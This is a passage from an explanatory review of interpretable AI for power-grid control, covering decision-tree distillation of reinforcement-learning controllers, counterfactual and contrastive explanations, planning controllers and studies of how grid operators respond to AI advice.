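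The weighting keeps trees small. On the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER matched the teacher's perfect score with a 769-node tree. DAGGER, an older method without the weights, needed a tree with 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

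Bastani and colleagues also construct a small problem in which a policy that takes the teacher's action at every step but one receives no reward, while a policy that differs from the teacher at almost every step receives nearly the full reward. A policy's agreement with the teacher and its performance therefore need to be tested separately.

### A 100-leaf tree for a 14-bus grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (June 2026), Dmitruka and Freivalds carried out all four steps on a grid with 14 buses, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads, simulated in Grid2Op. Their teacher network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and chose among 219 switching actions. They trained it for 200,000 steps with the RL algorithm PPO, skipping quiet periods.

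Dmitruka and Freivalds built the records only from states in which at least one line's loading exceeded 0.85. For each state they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels. The teacher was in control throughout, and they did not use VIPER's later rounds. They capped the tree at 100 leaves, which gave it 199 nodes and a longest path of 18 tests. For comparison, they fitted a random forest, a set of 100 trees whose predictions are combined, with 190,628 nodes in total.

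The tree's action matched the teacher's first choice in 78.3% of test states and was among the teacher's top three in 99.9%. The closed-loop test had 100 episodes of up to three weeks each (6,048 five-minute steps).

| Controller | Mean steps survived | Mean reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1,584 | 1,821 | 3 |
| Neural teacher | 3,884 | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 4,728 | 5,584 | 59 |
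| Random forest | 4,728 | 5,581 | 59 |

The student surprisingly beat its teacher by 22 episodes in 100, and the teacher's light training probably explains much of the gap. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The teacher's entropy fell during training from 5.35, close to the maximum for 219 actions, to 1.40, equivalent to an even choice among about four. The part of the network that predicts future reward accounted for only about 15% of the variation in that reward. When training stopped, the teacher was still choosing partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Dmitruka and Freivalds name this difference as one likely cause of the result, along with the focus on stressed states. They report no run in which the teacher always takes its most probable action, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes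 from the tree itself.

The tree survived 78% of all steps on average, while the best agents in van der Sar et al. and Zetto et al. survived more than 95% on grids of this size. The test conditions differ, but the controller that the tree beat seems to have been weak.

The teacher's behaviour was also easy to compress. It used 149 different actions in the recorded states, but two were far more common than the rest. One reconfigures substation 8 and appears about 2,700 times, and the other reconfigures substation 3 and appears about 1,540 times. In the published diagram of the tree's top three levels, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts the action at substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves predict the action at substation 3. The 99.9% agreement with the teacher's top three actions is therefore less impressive, because a policy that favours two actions so strongly will usually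 have both in its top three.

The random forest results support the same reading. The forest imitated the teacher better than the tree did, though it still matched the teacher's first choice only 63.3% of the time. Over all 100 episodes, it survived just two more steps than the tree, out of about 472,800. A few recurring switching actions may account for most of both students' performance. A fixed rule that applies only the two most common actions would have tested this, but the study's only simple baseline was doing nothing.

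The tree can also score well despite unsafe moments. In one episode it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line's loading above 1.2. Grid2Op tolerates short overloads, so the episode counts as a success, but a control room might judge it differently. Reading the tree's rules would not reveal the overload, because they leave out the resulting flows. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the tree as a candidate for decision support that would need limits on its actions, contingency checks and a conservative fallback.

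### Explaining the tree and explaining the teacher

If a company installed this tree, an engineer could trace any action through at most 18 tests and change a leaf that looked wrong.

However, the tree describes the teacher poorly. At 78.3% agreement, it would misstate the teacher's first choice in about 2,170 of 10,000 such states. Only 10.4% of the samples fall outside the large leaf, so if the test states have a similar distribution, at least half of the disagreements fall inside it. There, an engineer would see the tree's simplest rule, a single rule for substation 8, even though the teacher often preferred something else.

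Even when the tree chooses the same action as the teacher, its rule can misstate the teacher's reason. Dmitruka and Freivalds compared the controllers by permutation importance. The teacher depended mainly on line loadings, above all that of line 11. The tree depended mainly on topology, and its most important input was which busbar one particular element was connected to. By a measure built into the tree-fitting method, 14 of the tree's top 20 inputs describe topology and only two are line loadings. If the tree and the teacher both reconfigure substation 8, the tree's rule may refer to a busbar when the teacher was responding to a line's loading.

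Dmitruka and Freivalds see some advantage in this, because operators think about switching in terms of busbars and substations. They also warn that such rules may fail when the same topology occurs with different power flows. Busbar positions change mostly when the controller itself switches something, so some of the rules may just check whether a particular reconfiguration is in place and make it if it isn't.

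Distillation can also train the student to agree with the teacher. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that existing methods increase the student's reward without accounting for its consistency with the teacher. It adds a measure of agreement to the training signal and reports gains in both reward and agreement on the strategy game StarCraft II. A company that wants to explain a neural controller it already runs would need a method of this kind, and would have to report agreement in rare, dangerous states separately from the average.

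### Oblique trees and larger grids

An ordinary decision tree tests one measurement per node, which suits grids poorly because security often depends on sums. Suppose two lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, supply a town from different substations. If one fails, the other has to carry the whole demand, so the supply is N-1 secure only if the two flows, A and B, total at most 100 megawatts. An ordinary tree can only approximate this limit in steps, such as "A at most 50 and B at most 50" or "A at most 30 and B at most 70." An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of measurements at each node, so a single node can check whether A + B exceeds 100.

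Dai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled an RL controller for emergency load shedding at low voltage into an oblique tree. In their simulated case, the tree performed better than both an ordinary tree and the neural controller. They suggest that the tree could give dispatchers an intuitive explanation and run on field devices with little computing power. As on the 14-bus grid, the tree's better performance supports using it as a controller, but does not show that it explains the neural controller faithfully.

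Oblique trees can be impossible to read, because one node can contain a weighted sum of every flow, generator and load on the grid, with hundreds of terms. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding*, added a penalty that sets the weights of unimportant measurements to zero. They tested the method on model grids with 30, 73 and 118 buses, all with a high share of renewable generation. Their trees learned to predict whether a state is N-1 secure from 8,000 simulated states per grid, rather than from a neural network. The team then used the rules as constraints in the software that schedules power stations, and tested the schedules under 2,000 new combinations of demand and renewable output.

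| Model grid | Secure schedules without rules | With ordinary oblique tree | With sparse oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 62.2% | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| 73 buses | 76.0% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| 118 buses | 52.9% | 74.0% | 93.5% |

The sparse trees had about half as many leaves and gave better results on every grid, most clearly on the largest. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the rules with hundreds of terms overfitting the training states. They measured simplicity by counting terms and leaves, and did not ask operators to read the rules. Even with the sparse rules, 6.5% of schedules on the 118-bus grid and almost 15% on the 73-bus grid were insecure, so each schedule would still need a check with a power-flow solver.

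### Trees as security rules

Power engineers used decision trees to judge the security of a grid long before anyone distilled a neural controller. In *Decision Tree Based Transient Stability Method*, Wehenkel and Pavella (1994) built trees that use conditions before a fault to predict whether the French extra-high-voltage grid will remain stable after it. In *Decision Tree-Based Preventive and Corrective Control Applications for Dynamic Security Enhancement*, Genc, Diao and colleagues (2010) also used the boundaries in their trees to work out how to reschedule generation before a fault and shed load after one, on a model of the grid of Entergy, a US utility.

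The European project iTesla, which RTE led for four years from 2012, developed such rules into a tool for control rooms. As iTesla's *Final Report Summary* explains, the software simulates in advance the effect of each possible failure in many plausible grid states. A learning algorithm condenses the results into a separate tree for each failure and each type of problem, such as overload or voltage collapse. Closer to real time, the software applies the trees to the forecast and to variations of it. It discards failures that appear harmless and simulates the rest in detail.

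These trees can be very small. Arava and Vanfretti (2018), in *Analyzing the Static Security Functions of a Power System Dynamic Security Assessment Toolbox*, show one with three tests, two on active power flows (thresholds of −201.57 and −225 megawatts) and one on reactive power. Only one of its four leaves is labeled insecure. Arava and Vanfretti also checked iTesla's rules for 21 failures on a 44-bus model of the Nordic grid against independent simulations of 2,928 hourly states, and found them consistent.

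Results on French grid data were more mixed. The trees for voltage collapse worked better than expected, but those for overloads missed too many dangerous cases. A missed case is worse than a false alarm in this design because the software never simulates a failure it has discarded. iTesla concluded that improvement would take more varied historical data, information about the grid's topology and a way to check whether a tree is valid for current conditions. The 14-bus tree has the opposite weakness to this lack of topology information, since it relies on topology for most of its decisions.

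iTesla's approach does show one way to keep rules readable on a national grid, which is to fit many small trees to narrow questions. But these trees only give warnings. Choosing a switching action means comparing many possible changes, and one small tree per failure does not do that.

### Proving what a tree will do

Each leaf of a decision tree handles a definite range of inputs, so software can check a requirement for all possible states instead of a sample. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, used such checks for heating and cooling in a simulated five-zone building. Their original controller plans by trying random settings in a learned model of the building. They distilled it into one tree for Pittsburgh's climate and another for Tucson's.

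One requirement was that when a room is colder than the comfort range, the tree must output a temperature setting above the room's current temperature. The algorithm combines the conditions along the path to each leaf to find the range of states that end there. If that range includes rooms that are too cold, it checks the leaf's setting. The Pittsburgh tree, with 1,199 nodes, passed. In the Tucson tree, with 3,291 nodes, the algorithm found 88 faulty nodes and replaced their settings with the middle of the comfort range.

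The guarantee covers only which way the controller responds once a room is outside the comfortable range. An and colleagues could not prove that a comfortable room stays comfortable, since this also depends on the weather and the people inside. They used sampling to estimate the probability that it does, which was about 95% in both cities. Their trees also show that a controller can be verified without being readable, since software can check thousands of nodes that no person would read.

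Trying to prove that a controller is correct can reveal faults that tests miss. Bastani and colleagues distilled a controller for a simplified version of Pong into a 31-node decision tree that played perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position from which the paddle could miss the ball. The researchers added one rule at the top of the tree, repeated the check in under five seconds and proved that the new tree never loses.

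Some requirements for a grid controller would be as easy to check as the one for cold rooms, such as that the tree never opens a line while a parallel line is out of service. Proving that no action overloads a line is harder, because the proof must include the power-flow equations, which are nonlinear. In a similar proof for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation and covered only ten time steps. Dmitruka and Freivalds did no formal verification, and nobody seems to have published a proof of this kind for a distilled controller on a transmission grid.

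### Should the controller be readable in the first place?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is the wrong goal for high-stakes decisions because a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. By this standard, a tree with 78.3% agreement is far from a usable explanation.

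Rudin adds that a model can imitate another's outputs while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The difference between line loadings and busbar positions on the 14-bus grid is an example of the same problem.

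Rudin's other main argument is that readable models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, as grid measurements are. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and led to larger improvements. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

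The main objection for grid control is that large problems may need policies too complex to read. A topology controller has to choose long sequences of actions, whereas the New York models only predicted failures. On a large grid, the controller also has far more than 219 actions to choose from. *SkillTree* (2025) reports that decision trees often struggle with long control tasks that have many inputs. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below its teacher (4,014 points against 4,189). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree that approximates its teacher badly also performs badly. *Preventive security assessment* describes an early test on the grid of Brittany in which neural networks were more accurate than trees.

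A bigger tree preserves performance but is harder to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always trace the rules behind one action of a deep VIPER tree, but cannot work through the whole tree. Tracing one action may be enough for an auditor investigating a single event, but less so for an engineer who has to approve the controller. Even a single path can be long. The longest path in the 14-bus tree has 18 tests, while Rudin cites research that people can keep about seven things in mind at once.

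Rudin allows that some fields might need a black box, but had not found one that did, even in work on energy reliability. Whether topology control needs one remains an open question. The 14-bus result suggests that companies should at least try a readable controller before they install a neural one, but Dmitruka and Freivalds do not claim that the result extends to large networks. A more convincing test would distil a strong teacher on a larger grid, such as the 118-substation grid from the L2RPN competitions, include line outages, and report both how often the tree agrees with the teacher and how well the tree runs the grid alone.

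## Explaining an action by simulating the alternatives

A readable decision tree can show an operator why a controller splits substation 4 without showing how the split will affect line 9. To find that effect, an engineer has to simulate it by loading the current grid state into a power-flow solver and applying the controller's action. The engineer then returns to the same state and applies the actions the controller rejected. Comparing the results gives a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this action and not that one?" The method works for any controller because it doesn't require access to the controller's internals.

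The method suits grids better than most fields that use AI, because a grid company can compute the flows under a different switching action with solvers its operators already trust. In lending, for example, a bank cannot find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

### A worked example with three buses

Suppose three buses form a triangle, connected by lines of equal impedance. A generator feeds in 90 megawatts at bus 1, and a town draws 90 megawatts at bus 3. The route through bus 2 has twice the impedance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power, 30 megawatts compared with 60 on line 1-3. Line 1-3 has a limit of 50 megawatts, so its loading is 1.2. The other two lines have limits of 100 megawatts. A controller recommends moving 30 megawatts of generation from bus 1 to bus 2.

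| Action | Line 1-3 (limit 50) | Line 1-2 (limit 100) | Line 2-3 (limit 100) | Worst result of one more line fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 30 | 30 | 90 on line 1-3 |
| Move 30 MW to bus 2 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 90 on line 1-3 |
| Open line 1-3 | – | 90 | 90 | Town loses supply |
| Open line 1-2 | 90 | – | 0 | Town loses supply |

Opening line 1-2 makes the overload worse. Opening line 1-3 removes it without redispatch, but the town then depends on two lines in series, and a fault on either cuts it off. Redispatch costs money, but it brings the flow on line 1-3 down to its limit and leaves all three lines in service.

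The last column also shows that the grid is still not N-1 secure after the shift, which a one-line explanation such as "this relieves line 1-3" would omit. If line 1-2 fails, the 60 megawatts still produced at bus 1 all flow over line 1-3. If line 2-3 fails, line 1-3 has to carry the town's entire 90 megawatts. No redispatch can prevent this, because all the town's power then arrives over line 1-3, whichever generators produce it.

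A counterfactual explanation changes the situation instead of the action. If the town had drawn 75 megawatts, line 1-3 would have carried exactly 50 megawatts and the grid would have needed no action. To meet N-1 security, the town could have drawn at most 50 megawatts.

The table does not explain why the controller chose the shift. It would be the same if the controller were a neural network that had learned to move 30 megawatts to bus 2 every weekday evening, whatever the flows, or if it had picked the action at random. An operator who has to approve the shift mostly needs to know whether it is a good choice. An engineer who validates the controller also needs to know why the controller chose it, because a controller that picks a good action by accident one evening may pick a bad one the next.

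### Sensitivity factors and constraint prices

Conventional grid software already produces numbers that work as short explanations. One is the sensitivity factor, the change in a line's flow for each megawatt of generation moved from one bus to another. In the triangle, each megawatt moved from bus 1 to bus 2 lowers the flow on line 1-3 by a third of a megawatt, so removing the 10-megawatt overload takes a shift of 30 megawatts. An operator can check this in seconds without knowing anything about the controller.

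Similar factors for outages give the share of a failed line's flow that moves to another line, which in a triangle is all of it. After the shift, line 1-2 carries 10 megawatts, line 2-3 carries 40 and line 1-3 carries 50. Losing line 1-2 would therefore raise the flow on line 1-3 to 60 megawatts, and losing line 2-3 would raise it to 90. These match the figures in the example and don't require another power-flow calculation.

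These factors come from a linear approximation and hold for only one topology. If line 1-2 were open, each megawatt moved to bus 2 would relieve line 1-3 by a full megawatt, three times as much as before. Explaining topology control therefore requires new factors for every configuration being compared. The approximation also ignores voltage, so it cannot explain an action meant to raise voltage.

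Software that optimises for the cheapest dispatch also calculates a price for every limit, which is the amount the total cost would fall if the limit were one megawatt higher. Suppose power costs €20 per megawatt-hour at bus 1 and €50 at bus 2. Moving one megawatt of generation from bus 1 to bus 2 adds €30 an hour and reduces the flow on line 1-3 by a third of a megawatt, so the price of that line's limit is €90 an hour. This price applies only to the first 10 megawatts of extra capacity, because beyond that the line is no longer a bottleneck and more capacity would not lower the cost.

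Prices can also explain results that look like errors. In this example, one more megawatt for the town costs €80, although no generator charges more than €50. To keep line 1-3 at its limit, the software has to raise output at bus 2 by two megawatts, which costs €100, and lower output at bus 1 by one megawatt, which saves €20.

When several lines on a grid are at their limits, the limit with the highest price is the one where extra capacity would save the most money, but it may not be the one that holds back a given generator. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) gives an example with five buses and five generators of up to 500 megawatts each. The cheapest generator, at $10 per megawatt, ran at only 233.8 megawatts, while one that cost $30 ran at 485.9. Four lines were at their limits, and the limit on line 4-5 had by far the highest price, at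 $53.2. Fritz and Bukhsh calculated the smallest change in demand that would have brought the cheapest generator up to 400 megawatts, and that change relieved line 1-4 instead.

### Counterfactuals for dispatch software

To find that change, Fritz and Bukhsh put one optimisation inside another:

minimise ‖d − d₀‖₁, such that g is the cheapest feasible dispatch for demand d, and g₅ ≥ 400

Here d₀ is the actual demand at each bus, d is the hypothetical demand, and g₅ is the output of the cheap generator. The distance ‖d − d₀‖₁ adds up the changes at all buses, which favours answers that change demand at only a few buses. In the five-bus example, demand would have had to change at only one bus, from 140 to 190 megawatts.

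They also applied the method to the daily decision of which power stations to start. In a small example, a more expensive unit ran in the morning instead of a cheaper one. About 18 megawatts less demand at seven o'clock would have reversed this choice. The more expensive unit ran because demand rose steeply between six and eight, which a list of running costs would not have shown.

In Great Britain, market participants complain about "skips", where the system operator passes over a cheaper offer for a more expensive one. The operator publishes a dataset of its balancing actions, the reasons for them and the alternatives it dismissed. A counterfactual could give the owner of a skipped generator a more specific answer, such as that the operator would have accepted the offer if a town had used 50 megawatts more. Such an answer isn't always useful, since the owner can't control the town's demand.

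Fritz and Bukhsh generated 200 questions for each of nine test grids. On the largest, with 300 buses, neither of two standard solution methods answered any question within ten minutes. A faster version answered all 200, in 6.6 seconds on average and 29 at most. It saves time by assuming that limits that always applied in 5,000 earlier solutions will apply again, and that limits that never applied still won't. As a result, its answer may not be the smallest change. On the 30-bus grid, its changes averaged 21.1% of peak demand, compared with 5.8% for the best method. A generator owner who received the larger figure would think the decision was much less close than it was. Fritz and Bukhsh leave N-1 constraints to future work, so the answers would be incomplete for operators who dispatch with a security margin.

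Sometimes no dispatch satisfies all the limits, and the operator needs to know what would have to change to make one possible. In *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization*, Mohammadian, Van Boven and Baker (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a pattern of demand has a feasible dispatch. They searched for small changes in demand that would turn a prediction of infeasible into feasible, and checked the results with a conventional solver. On simulated grids with 30 and 300 buses, these changes made every infeasible test case feasible.

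The search returns several different solutions in milliseconds, while ordinary optimisation returns one. An operator can therefore choose between them, and might prefer to spread cuts over several districts or to reduce demand at a factory that has agreed to it. But the average adjustment on the 30-bus grid was about 11 megawatts, twice the 5.3 that an optimiser needed. In one set of options, the first cut about 4 megawatts in total and the second about 30. An operator who saw only the second would greatly overestimate the shortage. Mohammadian and colleagues used the linear power-flow model throughout, so their results do not show that voltages would be acceptable.

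### Changing the state and asking the controller again

Dispatch software has a known objective, so a counterfactual for it describes the real decision rule. For a neural policy, an engineer has to find the rule's boundaries by experiment, changing the grid state and rerunning the policy to find the smallest change that leads to a different action. This can show, for example, how far a voltage would have to rise before the controller no longer took the action, which attribution scores do not show.

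In the triangle, the engineer could lower the town's demand step by step. A controller that stops recommending the shift at 75 megawatts is responding to the overload. If it still recommends the shift at 60 megawatts, when line 1-3 carries only 40, it is either keeping a large margin or responding to something else. The engineer could also hold the flows constant and change only the hour of the day, to detect the network that acts every weekday evening.

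As with attribution, the altered states have to be physically possible. A general-purpose search might find that the controller would have stayed idle if line 1-3 had carried 50 megawatts and every other measurement had stayed the same. That state is impossible, because 80 megawatts would arrive at bus 3 and 90 would leave it. The remedy is to change only quantities that can vary independently, such as demand, wind and outages, and let a power-flow solver calculate the rest. Even then, a counterfactual may be too unlikely to be useful, such as one in which every city halves its consumption at six in the evening.

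There is little work of this kind on learned controllers. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, found few methods that generate counterfactuals for RL. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still describes applications only in simple settings such as grid-shaped mazes and Atari games. User studies in those settings did find that counterfactuals helped people understand an agent.

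Batteries and redispatch pose another difficulty because the action is a quantity, and almost any change in the state alters it slightly. One solution is to vary the actions instead of the state. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on earlier work that looks for a sequence of actions that changes only a few of the original ones and leads to a better outcome. For a battery, the explanation might be that charging an hour earlier would have avoided the evening shortage. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) plan to develop counterfactuals for grid controllers but report no results.

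### Splitting the reward into its parts

Reward decomposition comes closer to the controller's own reasons, because it breaks down the number by which the controller compares actions. Many RL controllers estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. If the reward is a sum of named components, such as survival, overloads and cost, a designer can train a separate estimate for each, so that

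Q(s, a) = Q_survive(s, a) + Q_overload(s, a) + Q_cost(s, a)

A single Q-value hides the trade-off between these goals, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out. Subtracting the components for one action from those for another makes it visible. With invented values for the triangle, the comparison might be:

| Component | Move 30 MW | Open line 1-3 | Difference |
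|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 9.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
| Overloads | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Cost | −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Total | 7.5 | 6.1 | +1.4 |

The controller accepts a higher cost because it predicts that the grid will survive longer. The explanation can cite survival alone, since that advantage outweighs the disadvantage in cost. But the table doesn't show which fault threatens survival, and its figures are the network's predictions, which may be wrong. Engineers can use wrong predictions to debug the controller. If it predicts that opening line 1-3 is safe but a simulation ends in a blackout, they know which estimate to investigate.

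The reward in RL2Grid has just these three components, and Marzari and colleagues weight survival at 1.0 and overloads and cost at 0.5 each. Van der Sar and colleagues list four components for a controller built for the 2020 L2RPN competition: operating cost, overloads, distance from the normal topology and spare line capacity.

Two obstacles limit the method's use on grid controllers. First, designers have to build it in before training, and it fits only controllers that choose actions by their Q-values. The widely used algorithm PPO trains a policy that outputs action probabilities directly, so a separate Q-estimate for a PPO controller would be a post-hoc explanation, with the usual doubts about whether it is faithful to the policy. Second, the best reward may have no separate components to split, like the plain survival signal that worked best for Zetto and colleagues, so a company might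 have to give up some performance to get this kind of explanation.

### Controllers that plan by simulating

Some controllers compare simulated alternatives before they act. For them, the comparison is part of the decision and not just a justification that somebody adds afterwards. The most elaborate ones, inspired by AlphaZero, build a search tree whose branches are sequences of switching actions and whose nodes are the resulting grid states. At each node, the search follows the action with the highest score

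Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of action a so far, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy network gives it. N(s) counts visits to state s, N(s, a) counts the times the search has tried action a there, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The search therefore uses the network mainly to choose which actions to simulate, and rates those actions by their simulated results.

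*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* includes a drawing of a search tree. Yellow nodes are states with a line loading above 0.98, red nodes are blackouts, and blue nodes are critical states that the grid reached only after a period of safe operation. The controller takes the action whose branch keeps the grid running longest. In principle, an operator could follow a rejected action to a red node and see how it would have led to a blackout.

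Results on the 118-substation competition grid indicate how much simulation contributes to the decision. A controller that took the network's top choice survived 50.4% of steps. Simulating the network's top 25 choices one step ahead raised this to 65.3%. A full tree search with access to the actual future, which no control room has, reached 76.9%.

The tree also leaves out some actions. The designers first reduced 72,958 possible actions to the 2,000 that a brute-force search had chosen most often, and the tree search stops once it has found enough states in which the grid recovers. An action missing from the tree may be harmful, or the tree search may never have tried it.

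Zetto and colleagues found that a search without guidance from a learned policy or value estimate did almost as well as the original guided version on the 14-substation grid, peaking at 7,220 steps compared with 7,250. A controller that acted directly on such a search would have no neural network to explain.

Nobody seems to have tested whether operators understand these trees or make better decisions with them. The AlphaZero study demonstrates its assistant but reports no trial with operators, and Zetto and colleagues leave explanation to future work, suggesting SHAP or LIME. Raw trees are probably too hard to read. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that visit counts and value estimates do not show users why the search rejected an alternative. Their system uses a language model to answer questions from the recorded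 tree, and it runs more simulations when a question concerns a branch that the search barely explored. Those extra simulations would fill the gaps in a grid controller's tree. So far they have tried the system only on a toy game about crossing a frozen lake, where 15 of 21 answers contained all the key facts, and have not tested it with users.

### When a prediction replaces the simulator

Simulation takes time, so newer controllers use a neural network trained to predict its results. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) created training data by replaying each of 2,860 post-outage states of a simulated 14-bus grid under eight actions. Demand and generation were the same in all eight replays, so any difference in outcome was due to the action.

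The controller predicts five steps ahead for each available action, carries out the safest one and then repeats the process from the new state. The grid failed in 53.3% of 90 test episodes when the controller did nothing and in 12.2% when it acted on the predictions. A controller that used the true simulator instead did only slightly better, failing in 11.1%.

They were much worse as explanations. In one example, a line's loading had reached 1.80 and the controller reconnected line 17, the only action that prevented a cascade.

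| Action | Predicted maximum loading | Simulated maximum loading |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.774 | 1.762 |
| Six redispatch options | 1.745–1.760 | 1.762 |
| Reconnect line 17 | 1.731 | 0.870 |

The ranking was right in this case, but an operator who saw the predictions would conclude that all eight actions were about equally hopeless. Liu and Tian consider a correct ranking sufficient for control. That may be true for automatic control, but a person who has to approve the action needs the correct loading. The ranking was also often wrong. Over all test states, the predictor put the best action first in 68% of cases and among its top three in 88%. A control room could use such a network to choose a shortlist, then run the real solver on it and display only the solver's figures.

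*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) uses predictions both to shortlist actions and to guide the final choice. On a simulated 36-substation grid with 66,978 actions, a network predicts the highest line loading after each action and keeps the 512 with the lowest. A policy then chooses among these, with its preferences adjusted to favour actions with low predicted loading. This took 0.9 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 184 for simulating every action, and earned 94.6% as much reward. However, the choice is harder to explain because the controller ruled out the other 66,466 actions on a prediction alone. If an operator asks about one of them, someone has to simulate it afterwards and may find that it was better than the chosen action.

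### Wrong models, fast events and missing alternatives

Every simulated comparison depends on the grid model. Suppose line 2-3 in the triangle has tripped, but a faulty signal still shows it as in service. The solver then calculates that the 30-megawatt shift reduces the flow on line 1-3 to 50 megawatts, when the line actually carries 90 before and after the shift. The table of alternatives would not reveal the error, because every row contains it. Checking the solver's figure for the present state against live measurements can catch the error, since that figure would already be wrong. Errors in forecasts are harder to catch. Controllers in Grid2Op plan with forecasts of demand and generation, and a comparison of outcomes an hour ahead may depend more on the wind forecast than on the action. Liu and Tian did not test their controller with measurement errors or an inaccurate grid model.

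A power-flow solver also calculates only the steady state after an action, not what happens in the seconds before the grid settles. The solver may calculate identical flows for two switching plans even though one of them would set off voltage swings that disconnect a generator. To compare the plans, an engineer needs to simulate the grid's dynamics, with models of the generators, their controls and the protection relays. That takes longer and introduces more assumptions.

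The number of simulations grows quickly when a controller has to check each action against possible line outages or plan several actions in sequence. The 118-substation grid has 186 lines, so checking the reduced list of 2,000 actions against the outage of each line takes 372,000 power-flow calculations. On the 36-substation grid, there are about 4.5 billion sequences of two actions. No controller compares them all, so "the best action" always means the best of those it considered. An explanation for an operator should therefore include the number of alternatives simulated and the rule for excluding the rest, and the operator should be able to add a missing alternative.

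## How operators respond to AI advice and explanations

An accurate explanation may not improve an operator's decision. There is little evidence from control rooms on how often explanations help. The operator studies below had one to 15 participants, and none measured whether an explanation helped operators catch bad advice.

### How advice changes an operator's work

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. For example, a faulty signal might lead an AI controller to recommend a plan that relies on a tripped line. A dispatcher who has confirmed a hundred good plans may confirm this one too, even though another display shows that the line is out of service.

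Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. An operator with calibrated trust might accept a routine evening plan after a glance, but check it by hand when two lines are out for maintenance and the controller's training included few such states. Trust can also be too low, as when an operator ignores a tool that would have found a cheaper remedy.

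AI advice can add to an operator's workload, the mental effort a task takes, because the operator has to understand and check the plan while still watching the grid. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) note in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. An explanation shown then competes with the alarms for the operator's attention.

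Operators at RTE know their part of the grid in depth and mostly look for remedies by hand in simulation tools. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) warn that persuasive recommendations from an AI assistant could gradually erode this knowledge, with potentially catastrophic results when the assistant fails. Operators get little practice in some skills even without AI. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, certain high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career.

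### Studies with grid operators

In the most recent study, *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026), 15 Nordic grid operators answered a questionnaire. They saw automation as essential because a more volatile power system needs more active balancing, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. They were hesitant partly because they had dealt with too many tools and outdated systems in the past, so some of their hesitation concerns control-room software in general rather than AI. Their answers do not show what they would do with a particular recommendation.

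TenneT tested its GridOptions tool in its own control room. The tool suggests switching strategies but leaves every decision to the operator. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) had each of the eight senior operators who used it work through 11 small tasks individually. Task success averaged 90 out of 100. Four operators made no mistakes, and the others finished with some help. Trust in AI tools was more moderate, at 69 out of 100.

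Three of the eight then worked more freely with the tool and rated its workload at zero and its usability at 92. The researchers had picked two of them for doing so well in the first round, so the ratings may be too favourable. The study shows that operators could use GridOptions, but not that they made better decisions with it, because nobody solved the same problems without the tool. The tool also never gave poor advice during the test, a gap that Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge.

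The TenneT study received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world Network operation*, which covers the project's progress to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring trust and workload. It does not yet include results from trials with people.

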